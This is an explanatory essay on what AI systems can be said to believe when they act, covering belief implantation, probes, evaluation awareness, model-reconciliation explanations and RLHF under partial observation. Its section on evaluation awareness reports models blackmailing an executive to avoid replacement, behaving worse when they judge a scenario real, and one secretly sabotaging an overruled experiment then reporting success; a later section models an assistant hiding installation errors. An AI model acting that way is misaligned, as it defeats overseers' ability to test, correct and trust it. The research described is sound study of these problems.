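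According to Schutz's 1953 essay, people keep making the second idealisation until they meet evidence against it. With another person, that evidence usually appears quickly, because people constantly show in small ways what they care about. An AI system that writes fluently and completes a hundred familiar tasks gives its user very little such evidence, even if it would treat the contract like any other file.

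## What an AI system can be said to know when it acts

An AI system that deletes the only copy of a contract may not have known it was the only copy, or it may not care about contracts. The user needs to find out which, because telling the system that there was no backup would fix only the first problem.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field, defines a rational agent as one that picks the act with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given its built-in knowledge and its *percepts*, which are everything it has sensed so far. The definition doesn't require omniscience. If nothing in the folder or the instructions suggested that the contract was the only copy, deleting it could be rational. But searching for other copies is also an act, so a system that could easily have searched and didn't may not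 meet the definition.

This is close to the evidence-relative standard, though it also counts whatever the designers built in, true or false. But it leaves out the time and computation that thinking takes. As Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report, Russell and Norvig also describe more modest goals. An agent with *calculative rationality* would eventually find the best act, but perhaps too late to use it. An agent with *bounded optimality* does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources. Bounded optimality seems the fairer test of a real system, because a system can meet it without finding something that no program could have worked out in time.

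In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a way to predict what a system will do without knowing how it stores or processes anything. The observer describes the system only by its goals, its possible acts and its knowledge, and assumes that it chooses acts that it knows will serve its goals. Newell counted as knowledge whatever an observer can ascribe to the system so that its behaviour follows from its goals. This is close to Dennett's view of belief, and it leaves the observer with the problem of inferring both knowledge and goals from the same behaviour.

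Newell's principle works best when the system knows which action will succeed. A system that knows only each action's probability of success must also decide how much effort to put into learning more.

### Three pulls

Suppose a program has three pulls in total on two slot machines, and its goal is to win as many times as possible. Machine A pays out with probability 0.5. Machine B's probability is either 0.7 or 0.2, and the program assigns equal probability to each. Its estimate for B is therefore 0.45, lower than for A. Pulling A three times would give 1.50 wins on average.

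The best plan nevertheless starts with B, because the program can use what it learns:

| First pull of B | Chance | New estimate for B | Best way to continue | Expected wins from the last two pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.45 | 0.59 | Pull B again, then switch to A if B loses | 1.18 |
| Loss | 0.55 | 0.34 | Pull A twice | 1.00 |

The plan yields 0.45 × (1 + 1.18) + 0.55 × 1.00 = 1.53 wins on average. The advantage is small and depends on having enough pulls left to use the information. With only two pulls, starting with B would yield 0.99 wins on average, compared with 1.00 for staying with A.

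Suppose that B's chance of winning is in fact 0.7. It will still lose on the first pull 30% of the time, and the program will then abandon it for good. An observer who knows B's true chance sees the program give up the better machine after a single loss, and expects it to win 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4 fewer times as a result. The observer may conclude that the program overreacts to losses or is biased against B. But given what the program knew, going back to B after a loss would have been a mistake, because it would have reduced the expected wins from the last two pulls from 1.00 to 0.84.

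### What a language model has to go on

A language model's knowledge is much harder to describe than the slot machine program's, which fits into a few sentences. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to fit a vast collection of text written before some date, the *training cutoff*. For each task, the model also receives a *prompt* containing the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. If it works as an agent, taking many steps with little supervision, it can use tools to search the web or open files, and it may have a memory that lasts between sessions.

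Each of these can mislead a system that someone has asked to tidy up a folder:

| Part of the stock of knowledge | What it might contribute | What might be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Contracts usually exist in several copies | This one doesn't |
| Prompt | "Tidy up this folder" | The user didn't think to mention the contract |
| Tool results | A list of file names | The names don't reveal which file matters |
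| Memory | A note that the office backs up its files | The backups stopped last month |

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) use the term *world model* for what an agent maintains about its task, surroundings, tools and itself. They count a record as part of this model if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise a later act. They also distinguish having a store of information from using it well. An agent with a good memory may still fail to reconcile a new fact with what it saved earlier. Models also tend to make effective use of far less text than they can accept.

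The crucial sentence may therefore be on page 300 of the log and have had no effect on what the system did, but it still matters for the evidence-relative standard.

### A model that rejected the date

A model's weights and its prompt can also contradict each other. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’ after refusing to believe it*, the model kept answering that it was still 2024, the last year in its training data, and accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, and it rejected those too. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

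The model may have given the evidence some weight, rather than ignoring it, but started from a terrible prior. Suppose it began with a credence of 0.01 that the year was 2025, and considered Karpathy's screenshots 20 times as likely if they were genuine as if he had faked them. Its credence should then rise only to about 0.17. If its credence had started at 0.9, the same screenshots should have raised it above 0.99.

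The low starting point is hard to defend, because a model's training data contains ample evidence that companies release models months after the training cutoff and that people keep using them long after that. A model that took this into account would expect the current date to be later than anything it had read. Gemini's suspicion of Karpathy made some sense given what it seemed to believe, but its belief about the date fails the evidence-relative standard.

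Karpathy noticed the problem because he argued with the model about the date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case that arose during ordinary work, when another user asked the model to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had decided to treat the text as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025 before editing it. Someone who saw only the edited text could easily have assumed that the model agreed with them about what year it was. These are anecdotes about one model, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

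### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can test what a model does with a belief more systematically by giving it a false one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince models of false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). They compared three methods. One put a persuasive statement of the claim in the prompt. Another edited the parts of the model that seemed to store the fact. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, continued the model's training on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true.

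A model can repeat a sentence without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues looked for signs of a deeper belief. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, all of which depend on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the claim, for example by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns.

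Models given the claim in a prompt generally used it in their work but often dropped it when challenged. Direct editing worked poorly throughout. Models trained on synthetic documents used the false claims and usually defended them, and longer reasoning made little difference. Absurd claims held up less well. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

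Defending a claim against every challenge is a slightly odd sign of belief, though. A sensible baker who hears that someone has tampered with her memory of oven temperatures should become less confident, and we wouldn't conclude that she never believed 450°F was right. By Popper's test of readiness to correct one's beliefs, the most deeply convinced models were also the least rational. Slocum and colleagues needed to measure how firmly the claim had taken hold, and resistance is useful for that, but it also measures stubbornness.

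They also looked inside the models. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to read some property from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones mostly classified the implanted claims as true, including the prompted claims that the models gave up easily. When the researchers trained probes to pick out implanted falsehoods, the probes caught all but the most plausible ones from the synthetic documents, such as invented news from after the training cutoff.

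A difference in activations doesn't prove disbelief, because training itself may leave traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences (2025)* examined models trained on false claims about topics such as baking and Roman concrete. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, made the traces fainter but also affected how far the models accepted the claims.

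### Believing something or going along with it

A model that bakes at 450°F because its prompt says so may be cooperating with the prompt without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the tag before each document, and then tested it on claims it had not seen.

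One of Sutradhar and Roger's examples is the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A user writing a travel guide then asks for an itinerary for Canada's capital that takes account of the altitude. When the original model played along with claims like this, it almost always mentioned that they came from its instructions. Sutradhar and Roger counted such answers as failures, because people don't normally cite the source of things they simply believe. By this measure, on simple questions, the original model believed the claims 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

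They also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared midway through the model's processing as it answered. False claims in the tag brought out many more of these words than usual in the original model, but in the trained model they brought out about as few as true claims did. This is decent evidence that the trained model was doing more than going along with the user, at least for models this small (most tests used one with 8 billion weights). But it still gave up its claims more readily under pressure than models trained on one claim at a time.

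Claims about the model's own situation are harder. Sutradhar and Roger tried using the tag to influence whether a model thought it was being tested, but it worked no better than putting the same words in the model's ordinary instructions. They measured only changes in behaviour here and do not claim that the model believed what they told it.

### Whether models act on the probabilities they report

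When nobody has planted a belief in a model, an observer can ask the model for one and check whether its choices fit. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition, and separately asked them to decide what to do about the same patient. They then looked for two patterns that should hold for nearly any sensible decision maker, without assuming they knew the models' preferences.

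If a model acts on the probability of illness it reports, its choices should shift towards acts that make more sense if the patient is ill as that probability rises. The report should also contain everything relevant that the model used. Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same 30% chance of a disease but orders tests for only half of them. If 40% of the patients it chose to test turn out to be ill, and only 20% of the rest, then its choices reflect information that its reports left out. Yamin and colleagues found discrepancies of this kind, though they were small in the strongest models, and described the models as ones that "know more than they say".

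Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could account for many different answers. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment would turn out. For each case, they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do. From some of the answers they inferred a credence *z*, which they used to predict the others with a rule of this form:

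logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The numbers α and β describe how the model tends to answer a particular question. Together they set a threshold, the credence at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β also determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a β of 3, for example, the model would order the test about 8% of the time at a credence of 0.1 and about 83% of the time at 0.3.

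For highly capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, asking for a probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

Smolin and Wilder also put the same decision in different words. A model might have to act if the chance of disease is above a third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. All three imply a threshold of one third. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the question was about a bet, much as people's choices about the 600 lives changed with the wording. The strongest model showed little of this effect.

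*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes (2026)* supports the same conclusion, though the two studies aren't fully independent because Wilder worked on both. In tasks about drones, medical triage and investment, most of the tested models made similar decisions when they held similar beliefs. Grok 4 was less consistent in the drone and triage tasks, especially when the risk was moderate or high.

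### Knowing where the wall is and walking into it

These results come mostly from single decisions in which the model only answers a question. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model that had to cross a grid, fetch a key and unlock a door, one step at a time. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves which positions it valued. The *belief-action gap* is how much worse the model's move was than the best available move, judged by that estimated belief and those inferred values.

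The gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to move at once to 0.27 when it reasoned first, so its moves fitted the estimated belief better after reasoning, even though that belief about its position was vaguer. The probes identified its exact square 35% of the time before it reasoned and only 13% afterwards.

I would be tempting fate to lean hard on the size of the gap.

Before the model reasoned, the inferred values predicted only 29% of its new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. After it reasoned, they predicted 45%. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how poorly the researchers understood the model's goals. The most telling evidence is three cases, similar to that of the flustered driver with the parking space, in which the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

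### When a model thinks it is being tested

A model's belief about whether its situation is real can matter more than its beliefs about ordinary objects. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model called "Alex" was told to manage a fictional firm's email and promote American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. The researchers had ruled out gentler ways of stopping him. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and most of the 15 other models did so at least some of the time.

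In a further experiment, Anthropic told Claude to work out, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. According to figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

Because Claude reached these conclusions itself instead of being assigned them at random, whatever inclined it towards blackmail in a particular run may also have inclined it to call the scenario real. It was also right whenever it suspected a test, and it had good grounds for suspicion. On his weblog, Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that the prompts placed many important pieces of information right next to each other, which is rare in real inboxes.

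If the belief did cause the difference, anyone who uses tests to predict behaviour has a serious problem. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs. It will then blackmail someone in 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 6.5%, or about 11%, of them. If it takes every real situation to be real, it will blackmail someone in 55% of those, nearly five times the rate in the tests. An evaluator who expects the two rates to match makes the same mistake as the observer at the two doors, inferring a goal from behaviour without asking what the actor believed.

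This is why researchers try to measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or belief that someone is testing it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) counted how often models said that a scenario might be an evaluation. In the scenario, managers at a fictional lab have overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 of 20. Models from other companies each did so in at most 2 of 20. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never mentioned an evaluation could plausibly still do so in up to about 16% of runs if tested further.

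Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned an evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. These numbers are too small to show that awareness has no effect, but they don't support the idea that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios since 2025, so the 96% figure describes an old model.

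One way around the problem is to make the model's belief irrelevant to its behaviour. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model reliably did this, an evaluator wouldn't need to know what it believed about the test. But checking that it does means comparing its behaviour under both beliefs, which requires some way to tell which belief it holds.

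### Stated reasoning as evidence

The most obvious evidence of what an AI system knows when it acts is the reasoning that many models write out beforehand, which can be very informative. In one run that Lynch and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would only restart it, so it had to intervene subtly. It then planted a file of zeros that made the experiment do nothing, and reported that everything had gone well. Its actions fit the expectation it had written down, and an observer who had read the reasoning in time could have predicted the sabotage.

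But the written reasoning can lag behind the choice. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where they could also identify when the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, typically about 520 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) earlier. An observer who reads the text after the preference settles as deliberation will often be reading about a choice the model has already made.

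The reasoning text can still shape the model's choice, even if it states that choice late. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, its choice tended to follow that text. Editing the activations directly had much less effect.

Training can also make a model's silence uninformative. Sutradhar and Roger trained one of their models further, rewarding it for acting on the claim in the tag without mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. It mentioned the tag less afterwards, but they warn that it may have learned only to stop mentioning it, without believing the claims any more firmly. Similarly, a developer who penalised a model for saying it suspects a test could teach it only to stop saying so. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention an evaluation, and they accept that this is far from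 enough to rule out subtler awareness of one.

An observer needs some reason to think that the model's words match its actions, just as with the conference guest who says she wants tea. The observer can check this by using the model's words to predict what it does next.

### Whether these are beliefs at all

Some philosophers and AI researchers think it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to AI systems. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models*, argues that a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" has only produced words that are likely to follow in human writing. Nobody thinks an encyclopaedia believes this fact just because it contains it.

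The implanted claims provide a partial reply to the sceptic. A model trained on the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F goes on to write faulty oven software and overestimate a bakery's repair bills, which an encyclopaedia with the same misprint would not do. The sceptic can answer that the model is only playing the part of someone who believes the claim. Readings of the model's activations count somewhat against this, since they can distinguish a model that goes along with a claim from one that seems to accept it. This evidence is still indirect, though, and the sceptic can reasonably ask why a shortage of words like "false" in those readings should amount to belief.

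Another objection is that models give one probability when asked directly and bet as if they held another. People do this too, and we still attribute beliefs to them. The objection is also much weaker for the strongest models, at least in the decisions that Smolin and Wilder studied.

A more technical worry is that an observer can find beliefs to fit the behaviour of anything, even a lectern. Both studies of reported probabilities guard against this. Smolin and Wilder note that a single number could encode any behaviour if the rules connecting it to the answers were complicated enough, so they allow only simple rules in which a higher credence makes the act more likely. Yamin and colleagues don't let the value of an act depend on the details of the case. Otherwise, they could explain any choice by assigning the chosen act a higher value in that case.

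Passing such a test does not prove that a system has a mind. A spreadsheet that calculated the risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would do extremely well on the medical questions. The language models are more impressive because the rules fitted in two areas also predicted their decisions in the third, but a sceptic could see this as a more versatile spreadsheet. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could agree with all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. An observer who wants to predict what a system will do has little need to settle whether it has beliefs.

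It does matter which thing has the belief. The same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, each with its own prompt and reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Copies of a model that had reasoned separately still tended to agree, so an investigator can learn something about what the system believed when it acted by questioning a fresh copy. But the fresh copy hasn't read the same files or followed the same reasoning as the copy that deleted the contract, and it may sincerely report a belief that the earlier copy never held.

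## Explaining an AI system's action to someone who knows different things

An accurate account of what a system believed can still fail to explain its action. Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building while its commander follows from outside, using a map from before the disaster. The robot takes a route that uses 12 units of battery, although the commander's map shows one that uses 7. If the robot reports that it compared all the routes and took the one that used the least battery, the report is true, but the commander can still see a route on the map that uses less. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) points out that people can't correctly understand an explanation built from the agent's own model if their beliefs differ from the agent's.

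The commander needs to hear that rubble blocks a corridor on the shorter route. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm for finding such facts, a process called *model reconciliation*.

### The smallest correction that works

The algorithm takes three inputs. The first is the model used by the planner, the program that chooses the robot's actions. This model describes the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The second is the observer's picture of that model. The third is a plan that is optimal in the planner's model but not in the observer's picture.

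The algorithm breaks the model and the picture into single statements, such as "the corridor is clear", and finds those on which they differ. It then tries out corrections to the observer's picture, always in the direction of the planner's model. After each one, it works out the cheapest plan in the corrected picture M, and stops if

C(π, M) = C*(M)

Here C(π, M) is the cost of the robot's plan π according to M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan according to M. The algorithm tries single corrections before pairs and pairs before larger sets, so the first explanation it finds is as short as possible.

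If the blocked corridor is the only difference, the search ends after one step. Before the correction, the robot's route has length 12 and the shortest route on the commander's map has length 7. After it, the shortest route on the map also has length 12. Showing only that the robot's route is passable would not have been enough, because the commander could accept this and still wonder why the robot didn't take the shorter route.

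The missing fact can also concern what an action requires. Chakraborti and colleagues describe Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking in the arm looks like wasted effort. The shortest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm.

### Explanations that later corrections can undo

Suppose the commander's map has two more errors, both about a side passage that would provide a route of cost 9 if it were passable. The map shows a locked door at the entrance, but somebody has since unlocked it. The map also doesn't show that the passage has flooded.

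| What the commander learns | Cheapest route on the corrected map | Does the robot's route look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | No |
| Rubble blocks the corridor | 12 | Yes |
| Rubble, and the door is unlocked | 9 | No |
| Rubble, and the passage has flooded | 12 | Yes |
| All three facts | 12 | Yes |

Mentioning only the rubble is still the shortest explanation. But if the commander later hears about the door, the robot's choice will look wrong again, even though everything the commander has learned is true. The commander had been ruling out the side passage for a bad reason, and now knows that reason is wrong but still doesn't know the good one.

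Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it. The shortest such explanation here includes the rubble and the flood but not the door, because unlocking the way into a flooded passage doesn't help. To find monotonic explanations, the algorithm starts from the planner's model and looks for the largest set of differences it can leave uncorrected without any combination of them making the plan look worse. The remaining differences form the explanation.

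A monotonic explanation is never shorter than the shortest one that works for now, so it can take the listener more time to follow. The extra time is probably worthwhile for a commander who will work with the robot all week, but less so for a passer-by. Doctors make a similar choice when they tell patients less than they tell other doctors.

How many corrections the method saves depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the observer's picture in three standard sets of planning problems. In one set, with ten differences, one or two corrections were always enough, while in another, with five differences, the shortest explanation needed four or five. The search can also be slow, because ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of corrections. In a block-stacking task, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten.

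An action may also have several shortest explanations. If rubble blocks the corridor in two places, either blockage alone explains the detour. The 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that people value such explanations differently even when they are equivalent in theory. A commander who plans to send in a digger may want to hear about the larger blockage, but the algorithm does not rank it above the smaller one.

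### Doing what the observer expects

A system can avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the observer, which is called *explicable planning*. The planner looks for a plan that it can carry out and that is close to optimal in the observer's model, even if another plan would be better in its own model.

Suppose the robot can climb over the rubble, but doing so brings the battery use of the corridor route to 16 units. If it climbs, the commander sees it take the expected route and asks no questions, but it uses 4 more units than necessary. If sending a short radio message is less of a burden than using those 4 units, the robot should take the longer route and explain. If the commander is directing three other robots and can't spare the attention, climbing may be better. A 2018 follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, also titled *Plan Explanations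 as Model Reconciliation*, describes planners that weigh the burden of explaining against the extra resources used by the expected plan, and can choose a compromise.

Explicable planning also doesn't correct the observer's mistake. The commander still thinks the corridor is clear, and may send a stretcher crew down it. If the robot can't climb over the rubble at all, it can't take the route the commander expects.

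### What people say when they explain a route

In the same 2018 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people naturally explain plans by correcting each other's maps. Participants played the robot in a search and rescue mission. For each of 12 plans, they saw the plan, the true map and a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated map to show that the plan was correct and optimal.

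One group of 12 people could say as much as they liked, and they mostly corrected every difference between the maps. Another group of 10 had to use as little information as they thought necessary, and most of their explanations matched the shortest ones the algorithm would give. The researchers excluded another five people who misunderstood the instructions.

This is decent evidence that people find the shortest explanations when they have a reason to be brief. But the maps were small and nobody was short of time, so it is weak evidence of how much people would volunteer in a real emergency. The researchers also asked for map corrections, which steered participants towards giving them. Even so, participants were less confident that the corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary, and many added notes in their own words. The exercise measured only what people chose to say, not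 whether it would have helped a teammate understand the plan.

### What the method needs and where it fails

Model reconciliation depends on knowing what the observer believes. The 2017 paper assumes that the planner has a complete model of the observer's beliefs, written in the same formal language as its own model, though it accepts that a real system would have to learn the observer's model. It also assumes that the observer is as good at planning as the planner. A commander who can't quickly compare a dozen routes may hear about the rubble and still not understand why the robot chose its route.

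*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes the first assumption as unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, because users would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe. Its method produces explanations without an explicit record of the user's beliefs. The explanations can also cover more than whether a plan is optimal, such as a disagreement about the starting conditions.

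Another approach is to use the observer's questions to find where the difference lies. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), users ask why the system didn't do something else, and the question becomes an extra constraint on the plan. If the commander asks, "Why not take the corridor?", the planner can find the best plan that uses the corridor and show that it costs 16. The planner can do this without the commander's map, but the commander has to think of the right question.

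The robot's own model may be wrong. If it has mistaken a fallen curtain for rubble, the algorithm will produce the same explanation as before, and a commander who accepts it will be wrong about the corridor too. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the observer to reply and correct the robot's model instead, but the algorithm only corrects the observer's model.

"The robot believes that rubble blocks the corridor" is a different claim from "rubble blocks the corridor". *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on the method, describes the observer's picture as an estimate of the *robot's* model. The first claim is enough to correct that estimate, and it explains the detour even if there is no rubble. The second also implies that the commander should change the map, and the commander should treat it as evidence rather than as a correction.

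For example, suppose the commander thinks there is a 10% chance that something blocks the corridor, and knows that the robot's sensors are right 95% of the time. After the robot reports a blockage, the commander should raise that chance to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. If trying the corridor costs 7 when it is clear and 18 when the robot has to turn back, the average cost of trying it is about 14.5. The commander can therefore approve the route that costs 12 while still thinking there is a 32% chance that the corridor is clear.

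Correcting facts also can't settle a disagreement about values. Suppose the robot's route passes a room where survivors are sleeping, and the commander would gladly use more battery to avoid waking them. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* notes that preferences could count as part of the model, so reconciliation would cover them too. The explanation would then be that the planner gives no weight to noise. This explains the robot's route but gives the commander no reason to stop objecting. The sensible response is to change the planner so that it takes noise into account.

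Another problem is that the method checks only whether the plan looks optimal to the observer. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's model, and note that the planner could otherwise offer explanations that are false according to that model. Without the rule, if the robot had wasted battery on a pointless detour, an invented blockage would satisfy the commander as well as a real one.

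### Explanations from language-model agents

A planner outputs a list of formal statements, but most people would prefer a conversation. *The Mirror Agent Model* similarly criticizes explanations based on a model's features, which may suit an expert who inspects the system afterwards but not a user who knows nothing about the model and reasons by common sense.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use several language-model agents to answer users' questions about a plan, adapting the answers to the user and the context. Their design can work with different methods of explanation. They built a version that explains conflicts between goals, where a user might ask why a robot can't search both floors before its battery runs out, and compared it in a user study with an interface that fills in fixed templates. This approach seems promising because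 a separate planner can check the facts while the language model handles the different ways people ask about them.

A language-model agent's own actions are harder to explain, because there may be no formal model to compare with the observer's. Suppose the agent that deleted the only copy of a contract had relied on a saved note that the office backs up its files, but the backups had stopped the month before. Changing the user's beliefs to match the agent's would mean telling the user, falsely, that backups exist. The useful explanation is that the agent relied on an outdated note, which the user can then fix.

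The agent's actions may also not follow from what it believes. Okcu and colleagues report results suggesting that an agent can have the information it needs and still fail to act on it, and they argue that different kinds of failure need different explanations. Model reconciliation doesn't help when a move wasn't optimal even in the agent's own picture, because giving the observer that picture won't make the move look sensible. An observer who assumes a fact is missing may invent one. An agent asked to explain its move may do the same, since a model's stated reasons don't always match what drove its choice.

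### Ratings from people who see only the log

People's incomplete view of what a system does can also affect how it learns to behave. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program learns from their choices to predict what they prefer, and further training steers the system towards behaviour that the program scores highly. Raters who see only part of what the system did can base their choices only on what they believe it did.

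Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this mathematically. Let G be the true value of a run, by the rater's own values, and let G_obs be the value that the rater expects it to have, given what the rater saw. Standard RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs. The rater can be wrong in either direction:

- overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)
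- underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that training favours with the best behaviour. The favoured behaviour shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the best behaviour, the rater overestimates its value more on average and it also looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if the rater underestimates its value less on average but its true value is lower. For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

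If what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and training favours a behaviour that isn't truly best over one that is, the favoured behaviour provably has at least one of these two faults. Neither fault, as defined, requires the system to intend anything.

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can attempt the second installation normally or add a command that hides any error message. A run is worth 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the assistant stops after the drivers, and −4 if the second installation fails. Hiding the failure subtracts a further *r*.

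When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Let *h* be the rater's credence that it hid one. With an invented 60% chance of success and *r* = 5, the averages are:

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to a trusting rater (*h* = 0.2) | Value to a suspicious rater (*h* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −6 |
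| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

A hidden failure is worth −9, but the trusting rater values it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. The trusting rater's feedback therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, while the suspicious rater's feedback trains it to log them. The effect switches at *h* = 5 / (5 + *r*), which is 0.5 here.

More suspicion from the rater isn't always better, though. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message, and the assistant can add a long report that the rater would rather not read. If the rater doubts that silence means success, they will reward the report, even though they would be better off without it. But a rater who too readily assumes that silence means success may reward the assistant for skipping the installation.

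These are toy examples, and Lang and colleagues assume that raters work out expected values, which real people don't do. But the basic worry has some experimental support. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites work from 2024 in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

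### Modelling what the rater believed

If the developers know what the raters believed, they can use this to interpret the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their installation examples. Standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three of the four. They attributed one of the three successes to luck.

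The failure happened because knowing a rater's beliefs isn't always enough to infer the rater's values. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The ratings therefore reveal only an average of how much the rater values these two kinds of success, and training may wrongly treat the rater as highly valuing success from an assistant that would have hidden an error. When the ratings leave no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's finding that a tiny error about the effects of an actor's actions can ruin the inference.

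Raters can't realistically have a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré suggest that they think in terms of *features*, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. In an old case that Lang and Forré use, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it, and raters watching a video thought it had succeeded. If the developers know the raters thought this, they can treat the good rating as praise for grasping instead of for hovering.

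In their framework, each feature *i* has a worth *Rᵢ* to the rater. The rating depends on how strongly the rater believes each feature is present (*eᵢ*), while the true value depends on how strongly it really is present (*tᵢ*):

rating = Σ *eᵢRᵢ*  true value = Σ *tᵢRᵢ*

The developers know the ratings and the *eᵢ*, solve for the *Rᵢ*, and use these to calculate the true value. Suppose a rater misses a security hole in a program and gives it 3 points because it seems to work and have no other notable features. From this rating, the developers learn that working is worth 3 points, but they learn nothing about how the rater values security holes. They could even wrongly infer that the rater likes security holes.

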